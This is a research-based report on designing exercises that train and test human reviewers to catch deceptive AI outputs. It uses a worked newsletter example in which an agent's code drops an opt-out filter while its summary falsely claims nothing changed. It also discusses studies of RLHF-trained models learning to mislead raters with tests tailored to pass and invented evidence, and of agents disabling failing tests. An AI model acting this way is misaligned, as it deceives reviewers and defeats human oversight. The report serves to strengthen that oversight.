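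Most exercises for human reviewers can avoid labelling the agent's motive. A code change with a false summary should be rejected whether the agent was scheming, confused or careless, so the label can be "the summary contradicts the code". Motive matters if reviewers also have to decide whether to report suspected sabotage. A planted item can teach them which signs justify a report, but it has no correct label for the agent's motive, because a designer chose the flaw.

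### One item from start to finish

Suppose a shop sends a newsletter every night, using a program that goes through the customers one at a time and skips anyone who has opted out. The AI agent's imaginary task is to make the program faster. The designer first writes down a requirement, which the reviewer will also see, that customers who have opted out must not receive the newsletter. Because the requirement is in writing, nobody can later dispute whether the flaw is an error.

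The flaw is that the agent's code, which now fetches all the addresses with one database request, leaves out the condition that excludes people who opted out. This is an error of omission, like those in Litvak's harder items. A subtler version could use yesterday's list of opt-outs, and a blatant one could write only to the people who had opted out.

The **misleading summary** reads: "Fetches all recipients in one request. Who receives the newsletter is unchanged." The second sentence is false, and it discourages the reviewer from checking who receives the newsletter, which is where the flaw is. To measure the effect, the designer can give some reviewers a version without that sentence. If they catch the flaw more often than reviewers who see the full summary, the sentence is misleading reviewers as intended.

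**The matched clean version.** The clean version has the same summary, but here the summary is true, because the request includes the missing condition:

- Clean: `SELECT email FROM customers WHERE opted_out = false`
- Planted: `SELECT email FROM customers`

The two versions are otherwise identical. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) recommends changing exactly one fact, because any other difference could explain why people respond differently to the two versions. But when Lavinda tested ChatGPT on chemistry results with five altered versions of one case, three changed more than the intended fact. One, for example, also added a claim about purity. No reviewer should see both versions of the newsletter change, because comparing them would give the answer away.

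An engineer who didn't design the item receives both versions without labels and runs them on three invented customers, one of whom has opted out. The clean version prepares two emails and the planted version prepares three, which confirms the labels. The engineer also looks for accidental faults. For example, the old program may have skipped closed accounts too, while neither new version does. The designer must then correct both versions, or a careful reviewer could rightly reject the "clean" one. It helps that the checker isn't the designer. In OpenAI's study, contractors tended to rate their own descriptions of planted bugs more generously than other people did.

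In the trial run, twenty engineers who won't take the real exercise review the change along with several others. Ten see the version with the planted flaw, and ten see the clean version. Suppose six reject the flawed version and one rejects the clean one. That looks like a useful level of difficulty, although with only ten people per version, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If nobody had caught the flaw, the designer would first need to check that the materials gave people a fair chance of finding it. An AI critic could remove the easiest items beforehand, as one did at OpenAI, but it can't show how hard an item is for people.

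The engineers should also explain their verdicts. If two of the six rejected the planted version because they disliked a variable name, only four found the flaw. A reviewer can also find a flaw without understanding it. In one of Lavinda's cases, ChatGPT eventually noticed a mistake in the units but still kept a conclusion that depended on it.

The designer writes the feedback before the exercise begins, much as OpenAI's contractors explained each bug when they planted it. Feedback for reviewers of the planted version could read: "This change should be rejected. The old code skipped customers who had opted out, but the new request includes them. To confirm the summary's claim that the recipients are unchanged, you would need to find a line that leaves these customers out, and the change has none." Reviewers who had the clean version need feedback too: "This change is sound. The condition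 at the end of the request leaves out customers who have opted out, so the summary is accurate."

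## How realistic are the exercises?

An exercise can resemble a reviewer's job in four separate ways:

- the item: whether the planted flaw and its summary look like something an AI agent would produce
- the surrounding task: whether the reviewer has the usual time, tools and workload
- prevalence: whether deceptive outputs are as rare as they are at work
- awareness: whether the reviewer knows that it is a test

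An exercise can be realistic in one respect but not in others. If a company shows an engineer ten real incidents in a quiet exam room, every item is authentic, but the engineer has fewer distractions than usual, knows it is a test, and probably sees more deception in an hour than in a normal year.

### Fake weapons that look fake

Airport screeners consider about a third of projected weapon images unrealistic. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images that threat image projection software had produced at their airport. At least 12 screeners rated each image. In 24% of the images, screeners saw a mistake in how the software had fitted the weapon into the picture. A bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an angle above a flat laptop. In 26%, they saw something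 no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. Some images had both problems, and 34% had at least one.

Most of the problems came from trays of loose items, where 65% of the images had at least one, compared with 8% for bags. Given the paper's split between trays and bags, these figures imply about 41% overall, not 34%, so the percentages are probably less exact than they look. The difference between trays and bags is still large, and it makes sense because an X-ray of a packed bag often doesn't show which object is on top, so almost any position is believable.

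When simulated threats contain telltale mistakes, people can learn to spot the mistakes instead of the threats. A screener who watches for objects that pass through shoes will catch some fake bombs, but this won't help find a real bomb, which can't pass through a shoe. The screen also confirms each catch, which strengthens the habit. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that hit rates, which averaged 88% at this airport, therefore probably overstate how many real threats screeners would find.

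The study doesn't show how much image quality affects detection, because it collected opinions about the images and didn't compare how often screeners caught the good and bad ones. The screeners had also spent an hour learning which mistakes to look for. When asked whether an image looked artificial, they agreed that it did for only 14% of the images. But an image could contain clues that screeners use without being able to describe them.

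Removing the unrealistic images would make the test harder. Screeners found images more realistic when other objects covered the weapon or the bag was cluttered, and both also make weapons harder to find. An airport's hit rate could fall after it removed those images, even if its screeners were as good as before.

Code exercises can have telltale signs too. For example, the colleague who plants the bugs may never write comments, or every planted change may affect security. To fix the first problem, a designer can have the same colleague make harmless edits to the clean items, so that missing comments don't reveal which items have bugs. To fix the second, the designer can include some sound changes to security code and plant some flaws elsewhere.

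### Misleading outputs that nobody planted

Even a planted flaw with no telltale signs reflects its designer's idea of deception. An AI model might mislead people in other ways, even if no one trained it to deceive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set out to show this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method of training chatbots. People rate a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the first model learns to give answers that score well. If raters tend to overlook a certain kind of mistake, the model can make that mistake and still score well.

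The researchers trained small models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In the reading task, 35 people had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, after seeing the model's choice and its argument. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

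The training made the outputs more convincing but barely more accurate:

| Task | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after training | All judgments that were mistaken, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

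The first of these figures is the share of faulty items that reviewers missed. Wen and colleagues call it the false-positive rate because they count "correct" as the positive verdict. In programming, the hit rate, or the share of faulty items caught, therefore fell from 70.4% to 52.1%. The students were still trying, as they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

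In a pilot study for the programming task, people had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After this training, its wrong programs often passed every test the students wrote. They were also harder to read, which made the students more dependent on those tests. In the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments.

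Wen and colleagues also tried an automated detector that examines a model's internal activity. In earlier research, this kind of detector was nearly perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues studied. Planted deception may therefore be a poor substitute for deception that develops by itself, although a detector's failure is only indirect evidence about human reviewers.

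Later work cast doubt on whether ordinary training had caused the problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the model received only the beginning of each story during training. They estimated that for 86% to 88% of the questions, this part didn't contain enough information to answer them. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded. A model trained this way can still learn to argue convincingly, but has little chance to learn to answer correctly.

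Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward model, the full stories and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer appeared to gain reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return. The original result therefore seems to have depended on more than the missing text. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human judgments. They also didn't retrain the programming model, for which the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was deliberate, since real raters can't check everything either.

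The human results are still useful for designing exercises, because people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, regardless of why the models turned out that way. But the study can't show how often ordinary training leads to such outputs.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports that training models only to be persuasive substantially increased bad behaviour, because the reward favoured whatever changed beliefs most, honest or not. Fabrication came partly from deception and partly from hallucination, in which a model makes something up by mistake. A coding agent's training would normally reward working code, so this finding is more useful for explaining how the problem can arise than for estimating how common it is.

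People can miss mistakes that aren't deceptive. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code stating what should be true at a given point in a program. They correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. For detecting incorrect assertions, that is a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, which gives a d′ of about 0.6.

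Designers can also copy the method that fooled the students in Wen's study. They could ask a few engineers what tests they would write for a code change, then plant a flaw that none of those tests would catch.

### Time, tools and workload

Reviewers may miss flaws when they are busy at work that they would easily find in an exam. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers who use AI agents. Twelve of them work at Microsoft, as do the researchers. Reviewing finished work was only one of four kinds of oversight. The developers also set rules before the agent started, planned the task with it, and watched it as it ran. To save effort, some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

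An exercise that starts with a finished code change leaves out the other three kinds of oversight. In the newsletter example, a developer who had discussed the plan with the agent might have asked about opt-outs before the agent wrote any code. The interviews can't show how common each practice is, because there were few participants and most came from one company.

Developers also seem to read less carefully than an exam would encourage. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reports a survey in which only 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Almost all (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who said they read carefully reported fewer such cases, but self-reported diligence is weak evidence.

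If reviewers get an hour per change in the exam but five minutes at work, their scores show what they can do, which may be much better than what they usually do. A company could test its reviewers under both time limits. If they catch 80% of the flaws in an hour but only 40% in five minutes, they already have the skill, and giving them fewer changes to review would probably help more than a course would. If they catch 40% either way, more time won't help.

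Exercises should also include realistic results from the tools reviewers use. After the newsletter change, all the program's tests might pass because nobody had written one for opt-outs. The exercise should show the reviewer those passing tests, since at work they would be a strong reason to approve the change.

### How rare deception is

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and colleagues demonstrated it with a simulated baggage search. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Targets can be even rarer in real work, such as North American breast screening, where about three or four women in every thousand have cancer (Wolfe, 2016, *Use-inspired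 basic research in medical image perception*).

The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. So reviewers may miss an unusual form of deception even if AI agents mislead people fairly often.

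Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, write that false alarms usually fall along with hits, which suggests that people become more reluctant to flag anything. Eye tracking shows that they also look at fewer objects. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that many misses were hasty button presses, which people corrected when they had the chance. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) attributes most misses to lapses of attention.

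A company's response should depend on the cause. Asking "Are you sure?" before an approval could catch a hasty click, but it won't help a reviewer who hasn't been paying attention for the past three files.

None of these experiments involved AI outputs, and looking for a knife in an X-ray takes seconds, while reviewing a code change may take minutes or hours. Phishing is a somewhat closer comparison. In *Hacking the Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), each person handled 300 emails in a simulated office job. Attacks succeeded significantly more often when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%, although at 1% each person received only three attacks.

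Rarity also affects how often a warning is right, even if reviewers don't change at all. Let p be the prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Then

share of flags that are right = pH ÷ [pH + (1 − p)F]

With a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, reviewing 10,000 outputs gives these results:

| Deceptive outputs | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
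|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80% |
| 1,000 (one in ten) | 800 | 1,800 | 31% |
| 200 (one in fifty) | 160 | 1,960 | 7.5% |
| 10 (one in a thousand) | 8 | 1,998 | 0.4% |

If half the items in a test were deceptive, most of these reviewers' warnings would be right, but if only one output in a thousand is deceptive at work, almost all of their warnings there will be wrong. For half of those warnings to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.08% with no change in the hit rate. The reviewers' sensitivity (d′) would have to rise from about 1.7 to about 4.0.

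These numbers make the prevalence effect look more reasonable. If the reviewers keep the same d′ but become more reluctant to flag, so that their hit rate falls to 50%, their false-alarm rate falls to about 4.6%. In 10,000 outputs, ten of them deceptive, they catch three fewer deceptive outputs but raise about 1,500 fewer false alarms. This could be a sensible trade if a missed output does damage that takes an afternoon to repair, but a terrible one if it lets an attacker into the company's systems.

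### Planting more than there really is

Planting more deceptive items lets reviewers see them often enough to stay alert, but it also teaches them to expect far more deception than actually occurs.

Some evidence suggests that the remedy works. Only one of the seven approaches that Wolfe's group tried improved detection of rare targets. It added short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the bursts also increased false alarms. In a 2013 study, Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, with many weapons in the fourth set and few in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, according to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*. One more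 set is too short to show whether the benefit would last for weeks.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) spread the extra targets through the task instead, which is closer to how airports project fake weapons. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar-looking Ls. Ordinarily, 10% of the 250 displays contained a T. About half the students also did the task, before or after the ordinary version, with 50 extra displays mixed in. These all contained a T and were followed by feedback, and they raised the overall share of displays with a T to 25%. With the extra displays, the students found more of the ordinary Ts and their false-alarm rate stayed below 2.2%, so their sensitivity had improved. The other students had a single burst of extra displays, which worked about as well.

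In later experiments in the same paper, however, students had to look for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended more on how often it appeared in the extra displays than on the feedback. Eye tracking showed that students looked more readily at shapes resembling the letter they had often seen, but didn't inspect more of the display.

If reviewing code works the same way, planting many login flaws will make engineers better at finding login flaws but not much better at spotting misleading claims about newsletters. A company would need to plant several kinds of deception, and each kind would then appear less often. But code review depends more on reasoning than on noticing shapes, so practice with one kind of deception may help more with other kinds.

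In a simulated baggage search, people raised more false alarms when 98% of bags contained a target, according to an abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). No company would plant that many deceptive items in live work, but a training course could easily come close. Planted items may also be worse value than a second reader. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), adding test images to breast screening didn't improve sensitivity over having two people check each case.

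The dilemma is easier to manage if the share of deceptive items depends on the purpose of the exercise. Practice can use many, because people need examples to learn from, as long as the trainer says how rare they are at work and includes some sessions with few or none. Live checks need a lower share, since every planted item takes up reviewing time. In a test, a high share saves time, but the company should use the hit and false-alarm rates to estimate how often flags would be right at the real prevalence. This estimate will still overstate hits if reviewers flag less when deception is rare.

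### Knowing that it is a test

Reviewers may know that a session is a test or, like airport screeners, only that planted items sometimes appear in their work. Reviewers who know they are being tested have a reason to be unusually careful. But the people in Wen's experiment knew their task was to judge whether outputs were correct, and they still accepted many wrong ones.

People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, and taking extra care doesn't necessarily prevent this. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people as they searched improved detection overall but didn't reduce this prevalence effect. Reviewers who know they are being tested might therefore catch more deceptive outputs than they would at work, yet still miss more when deception is rare. Unannounced tests can help to check the scores from announced ones.

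An announced test can also give away what to look for. In an experiment that Wolfe describes, 24 radiologists searched chest scans for signs of lung cancer, and only four reported a picture of a gorilla that researchers had placed in one of the scans. The others would very likely have found it if they had been told to look for a gorilla. An engineer at work mainly checks whether a change does its job, so a test headed "Find the misleading summaries" would remove much of the difficulty. A more realistic instruction would be "Decide which of these changes should go into the product."

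### Does more realism mean more learning?

Research on medical simulators suggests that extra realism often adds little to learning. *The minimal relationship between simulation fidelity and transfer of learning* (Norman, Dore and Grierson, 2012) reviewed 24 studies that compared more and less realistic simulators. The trainees were learning to interpret heart and lung sounds, perform surgical techniques, or manage emergencies such as cardiac arrest. Both kinds of simulator worked better than no training, but nearly all the studies found no significant advantage for the more realistic ones, and the average difference between the two kinds was 1% to 2%.

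The review covered medical skills, and nobody was trying to deceive the trainees. Still, the review is a good reason not to spend a large training budget on an exact copy of the company's review software.

One reply is that the studies compared the wrong kind of realism. Matching the thinking a job requires may matter more than matching its appearance. For example, one version of the newsletter exercise might be a plain printout in which the reviewer has to compare the summary with the code. Another might run in the real review software, but with a spelling mistake in the code that gives the flaw away. The printout looks less like the job but gives better practice, because the reviewer has to make the comparison the job requires.

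Practice on one version of a task may not fully prepare people for another, even when both seem to require the same thinking. In a baggage-screening study, sixteen volunteers got better at finding knives in X-ray pictures, but most of the improvement didn't carry over to knives of other sizes, according to innovations report's *Airport baggage screeners may need continuing education, study indicates*. Similarly, if an exercise always hides the flaw in a database request, reviewers could improve mostly at finding flaws there.

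Reviewers may also be able to learn without seeing any threats. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports that novices who learned to recognise 14 kinds of permitted items could then search bags effectively for prohibited ones. Code reviewers might similarly study how the newsletter program should treat each type of customer. They could then notice any change in who receives the newsletter, including changes the exercise designers had not thought to plant.

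This kind of practice doesn't require realistic deception, but a test of the same skill does. If the planted flaws in a test are easier to spot than real ones, the scores will overstate how well reviewers catch real flaws, even if practising on the planted ones taught them a great deal.

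## Does training improve judgment or only raise suspicion?

Short courses usually help people catch more AI-made fakes, and in several experiments people also got better at telling fakes from genuine items. Some courses also made people reject more genuine items, and there is little evidence on whether the skill carries over to fakes from an unfamiliar AI system. Most of the experiments used photographs of people, which participants judged by eye in under a minute. Code reviewers have more time and can check claims against the code, so the gains may not be the same size in code review.

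### A half-hour course for intelligence analysts

The participants who most resembled professional reviewers were 32 US government intelligence analysts. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) had them judge 40 images, attend a 30-minute online talk and then judge 40 more. About half the images were real photographs. The analysts could zoom in and take as long as they liked, and spent an average of 27 seconds on each image.

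The talk used 50 AI-made images to show typical faults, such as distorted hands, waxy skin, objects that couldn't work and shadows that didn't match the light. It also included seven real photographs with ordinary flaws, such as damage from file compression, to teach analysts that an odd patch doesn't prove an image is fake.

The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. It attributes this mainly to a 14.2-point gain on real images, compared with only 4 points on AI-made ones. These figures seem to come from a mistake in the analysis. If correct, they would be unusual, since courses like this mostly help people with fakes.

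The researchers divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts judged set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. By the paper's estimates, the group that finished with set A improved by about 10 points and the group that finished with set B improved by about 1. The reported 9 points is the difference between the two improvements. If set A was easier, a difference like this would appear even if the talk had taught the analysts nothing.

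A better way to measure the effect is to compare scores on the same images before and after the talk. The published estimates give these figures:

| Images | Accuracy before the talk | Accuracy after the talk |
|---|---|---|
| Real, set A | 67% | 71% |
| Real, set B | 61% | 63% |
| AI-made, set A | 78% | 87% |
| AI-made, set B | 77% | 84% |

Accuracy rose by an average of about 3 points on real images and 8 points on AI-made ones, or between 5 and 6 points overall. So the analysts improved mainly at catching fakes, but the paper concludes the opposite. Its claim that accuracy on close-up portraits rose by 39.8 points has the same problem.

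Other results in the paper support the smaller figure. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics improved by 9.2 points on average, those with less than a year's experience by 5.4 points, and those with more experience by 2.0 points. The three groups were about the same size, so the overall improvement can't have been 9 points.

The talk still seems to have improved the analysts' judgment. In a separate analysis unaffected by the mistake, Kamali and colleagues found that sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36. The analysts also became slightly more willing to call images fake, but that change could have been chance. Their written comments became somewhat more specific. Before the talk, a typical comment was "fingers", whereas afterwards one analyst wrote that "doors don't open unto empty space".

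Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the analysts had already judged 40 images by the time of the second test. Every analyst attended the talk, so there was no group that took both tests without it to show how much practice contributed. The second test came straight after the talk, so the study can't show whether the improvement lasted.

### Fakes caught and real images rejected

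In other experiments, people caught many more fakes after training but also rejected more real images. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces*, Chen, Seo and colleagues (2025) tested one course that pointed out visible faults and another that showed how AI systems generate faces. According to a summary by Kamali and colleagues, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on fake faces and fell by 5 on real ones.

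Changes of this size would usually mean people had become both more skilled and more suspicious. For example, if before the course they caught 50% of fakes and wrongly flagged 30% of real faces, d′ would rise from about 0.5 to 0.9. If fakes were rare, the extra false alarms would still far outnumber the extra fakes caught.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested a five-minute course. It pointed out the faults in six AI-made faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then gave ten practice questions with feedback. They compared trained and untrained people, both among ordinary participants and among "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. Nobody took the test twice, so the difference between the trained and untrained groups can't come from earlier practice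 on it.

Ordinary participants caught 31% of the fakes without training and 51% with it, but flipping a coin for every face would catch about 50%. The average d′ was −0.49 without training, which means that people called real faces fake more often than they did AI-made ones. With training it was −0.07, or about the level of guessing. The course corrected a misleading impression that AI-made faces look more real than real ones, but it didn't make people useful detectors.

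The super-recognisers did much better. They caught 41% of the fakes without training and 64% with it, and their d′ rose from 0.02 to 0.74. Their average scores imply that they wrongly flagged about 37% of real faces with or without training, while the rate for ordinary participants rose from about 46% to 51%.

The table compares the results for fake and real images. The figures for real faces in Gray's study are estimates from average scores.

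| Participants | Change in fakes caught | Change in real images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysts (Kamali and colleagues) | +8 points | +3 points |
| Chen and colleagues' participants | nearly +20 points | −5 points |
| Ordinary participants (Gray and colleagues) | +20 points | about −5 points |
| Super-recognisers (Gray and colleagues) | +23 points | about 0 |

Gray and colleagues also showed new participants one real and one AI-made face together and asked which was fake. General suspicion doesn't help here, because one face is always fake. Ordinary participants chose correctly 42% of the time without training and 48% with it, while super-recognisers improved from 54% to 64%. This confirms that the course taught people something, but the gains were smaller than the rise in fakes caught would suggest.

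Trained people also looked for longer. When shown one face at a time, ordinary participants typically took 3.0 seconds with training and 1.6 without, while super-recognisers took 4.3 seconds with training and 2.2 without. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from slowing down. A company testing a course for code reviewers could check for this by telling an untrained comparison group to take more time.

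### What to teach

Training doesn't have to make people distrust real images. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons with no training in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. The lessons were written tips, the same tips with example pictures, a game about spotting faults, practice with feedback, and an explanation of how AI systems generate images. The most effective lessons improved performance on fakes by up to 13 points without reducing trust in real images.

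According to Kamali and colleagues, explanations with example pictures worked best in that study. Written advice alone may not be enough. Gray and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who received advice or labelled examples were correct about 60% of the time, compared with 51% for untrained people, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Courses may also need to show what genuine items look like. Kamali and colleagues suggest that seeing many varied examples, along with ordinary camera faults, helped their analysts with real images. They didn't test this by giving the talk without the real photographs, but including genuine items is a sensible precaution. A course for code reviewers could include safe changes that look suspicious, such as one that deletes a security check because another part of the program already performs it.

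Researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) taught 45 participants to use their overall impression of a face instead of looking for faults. The participants had to pick the AI-made face out of a group, and their average accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, according to the Australian website Childmags. ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* describes a second group, in Canada, that improved just as much. General suspicion can't explain these gains, since the participants always knew that one of the faces was fake. For the same reason, the test can't measure how often they would wrongly flag a real face seen on its own.

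Reviewers of code would probably find overall impressions less useful, since a doctored change can read just like a sound one.

### Lies and fake news

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in lie detection. In 2016, Hauch and colleagues combined 30 studies that compared trained and untrained people. Training improved accuracy on lies by about 0.42 standard deviations but made almost no difference to accuracy on truthful statements (0.06). This suggests a modest gain in skill, since people caught more lies without doubting more truths. This is more encouraging than the finding that experienced police investigators were readier to see lies but no better at detecting them.

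Courses about the content of people's statements worked better than those about gestures or tone of voice. When a course taught signs of truthfulness instead of signs of lying, people improved only at judging truthful statements. A company could similarly teach engineers who review code to confirm that a summary is accurate, as well as to notice when it isn't. But participants in lie-detection experiments usually can't check the facts, so the size of their improvement is a poor guide to how much engineers would improve.

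Games about misinformation have a worse record. In *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, players learn the tricks behind fake news by producing it themselves. Early studies found that players rated fake news as less reliable after playing. In 2023, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed five of these studies to check whether players had become more discerning or only more suspicious. Where the true and false news items were comparable, the games had made players more likely to call any item false, but no better at telling true from false.

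The code review exercises most like these games have engineers plant flaws for their colleagues to find. This may still be good practice, but a company would need to check that the engineers hadn't just become more suspicious of everyone's code.

### General and specific courses

People seem to learn more from a course about one AI system than from a general course about several. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, trained 524 people to recognise AI-made faces. The faces came from five generators: three specialised face generators (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD), the open image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), and OpenAI's image generator, accessed through GPT-5.

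The researchers assigned each person to one generator and one kind of course. The general course covered all five generators in a five-minute video and ten practice questions. Each specific course covered only the person's assigned generator, in a video of one to three minutes and five practice questions. Everyone took a test before the course and another with different images afterwards. In half the questions, people saw one image and decided whether it was real. In the other half, they saw a real and a fake image together and chose the real one.

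| Generator | One image, general course | One image, specific course | Two images, general course | Two images, specific course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% | 62.0% → 74.1% | 62.0% → 74.6% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% | 67.5% → 81.6% | 66.5% → 89.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% | 79.2% → 86.8% | 77.8% → 93.7% |
| SD3.5 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% | 92.7% → 93.2% | 97.2% → 98.8% |
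| GPT-5 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% | 80.8% → 85.3% | 89.1% → 96.1% |

The specific courses produced larger gains in nine of the ten comparisons, even though they were shorter. Most of these differences could be due to chance, because each group had only about 50 people. The advantage was statistically clear for SD3.5 and GPT-5 when people saw one image at a time. Accuracy on SD3.5 questions fell by 6.8 points after the general course but rose by 8.0 after the specific one.

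The fall in accuracy came from real photographs. People already recognised more than 90% of the SD3.5 fakes, so the general course could hardly improve their detection of fakes, but it led them to reject more real faces. Accuracy on real faces also fell after the general course for people assigned to StyleGAN3 and GPT-5. The researchers found no significant fall after any specific course. Guo and colleagues suggest that a long list of possible faults gives people too much to remember and leads them to treat common features as signs of a fake.

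The study had no untrained group, so some of the gains may have come from practice. But practice can't easily explain why one course did better than the other, since both groups took the same tests.

Code reviewers usually know which agent wrote a change, whereas someone looking at a photograph online may not know where it came from. A company could therefore teach its reviewers about the habits of the agents they work with. If one agent often disables failing tests and another tends to invent missing files, separate short lessons might work better than one course on every kind of deception. The company would have to update the lessons whenever it changed agents.

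### Five months later

Guo and colleagues invited everyone back after five months, and 342 people returned. They repeated the second test without seeing the course again. Their scores showed no significant decline from those just after the course in any of the 20 conditions compared. The changes ranged from a fall of 7.3 points to a rise of 6.4.

This is encouraging, but people may still have forgotten some of what they learned. Each group had shrunk to about 34 people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate decline. The largest fall, among people who had taken the general course and were judging pairs with StyleGAN2 faces, was more than half the original gain. The people who came back may also have been the most interested, and may have remembered some images from the earlier test.

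The researchers added 20 new images to check whether people had learned more than the answers to particular questions. Accuracy on the new images was similar, but the researchers hadn't matched them to the old ones for difficulty, so a small decline could have gone unnoticed.

The new fakes still came from each person's original generator. The study therefore gives some evidence that people can apply what they learned to new images months later. It can't show how they would do with an unfamiliar generator, because even people who took the general course had already learned about the generator in their test.

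### Unfamiliar generators

There are good reasons to doubt that training on one generator would help much with another. Before designing the courses, Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each generator for 18 kinds of visible fault. The StyleGAN3 faces had 13 of these, including misshapen teeth, mismatched earrings and strange patterns in the skin. The GPT-5 faces had only five, most commonly an overly perfect appearance. Only two occurred in both: hair that merged with the skin and oversimplified backgrounds.

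Someone who had learned to look for bad teeth and odd earrings would find little wrong with a GPT-5 face, and might become more confident that it was real. Newer fakes aren't necessarily harder to spot. Before training, people found GPT-5 faces easier to recognise as fake than those from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020. But a new generator can make different mistakes, which a course can't cover until someone has discovered them.

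Researchers could test this directly by training people on StyleGAN3 and testing them on GPT-5, alongside an untrained group. A company can do something similar with planted items. If its course covers disabled tests, invented files and missing security checks, the final test could also include a kind of problem the course never mentioned, such as summaries that exaggerate how much faster a change makes the program. If reviewers improve only on the three kinds they practised, the company shouldn't expect them to catch others.

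Code reviewers may have an advantage because some review methods don't depend on recognising a particular mistake. Comparing every claim in a summary with the code would expose many kinds of false claim, whichever agent made them. None of the image experiments tested a method like this.

### Resisting persuasion

Being misled by a chatbot differs from misjudging a photograph because the chatbot can adapt its arguments and the person may never stop to ask whether it is honest. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a 15-minute game in which people play a language model in training. Players predict the next word in a sentence, imitate sample answers, and choose the responses that would earn the highest reward. The game also includes examples of persuasion and manipulation.

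The researchers assigned 274 people either to play the game or to watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, tried to get money by any means for no particular cause, or recommended certain hotels. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among those who had played the game. A 42% drop in the odds is a smaller drop in the share of people persuaded. If half of the video group had been persuaded, for example, about 37% of the players would have been.

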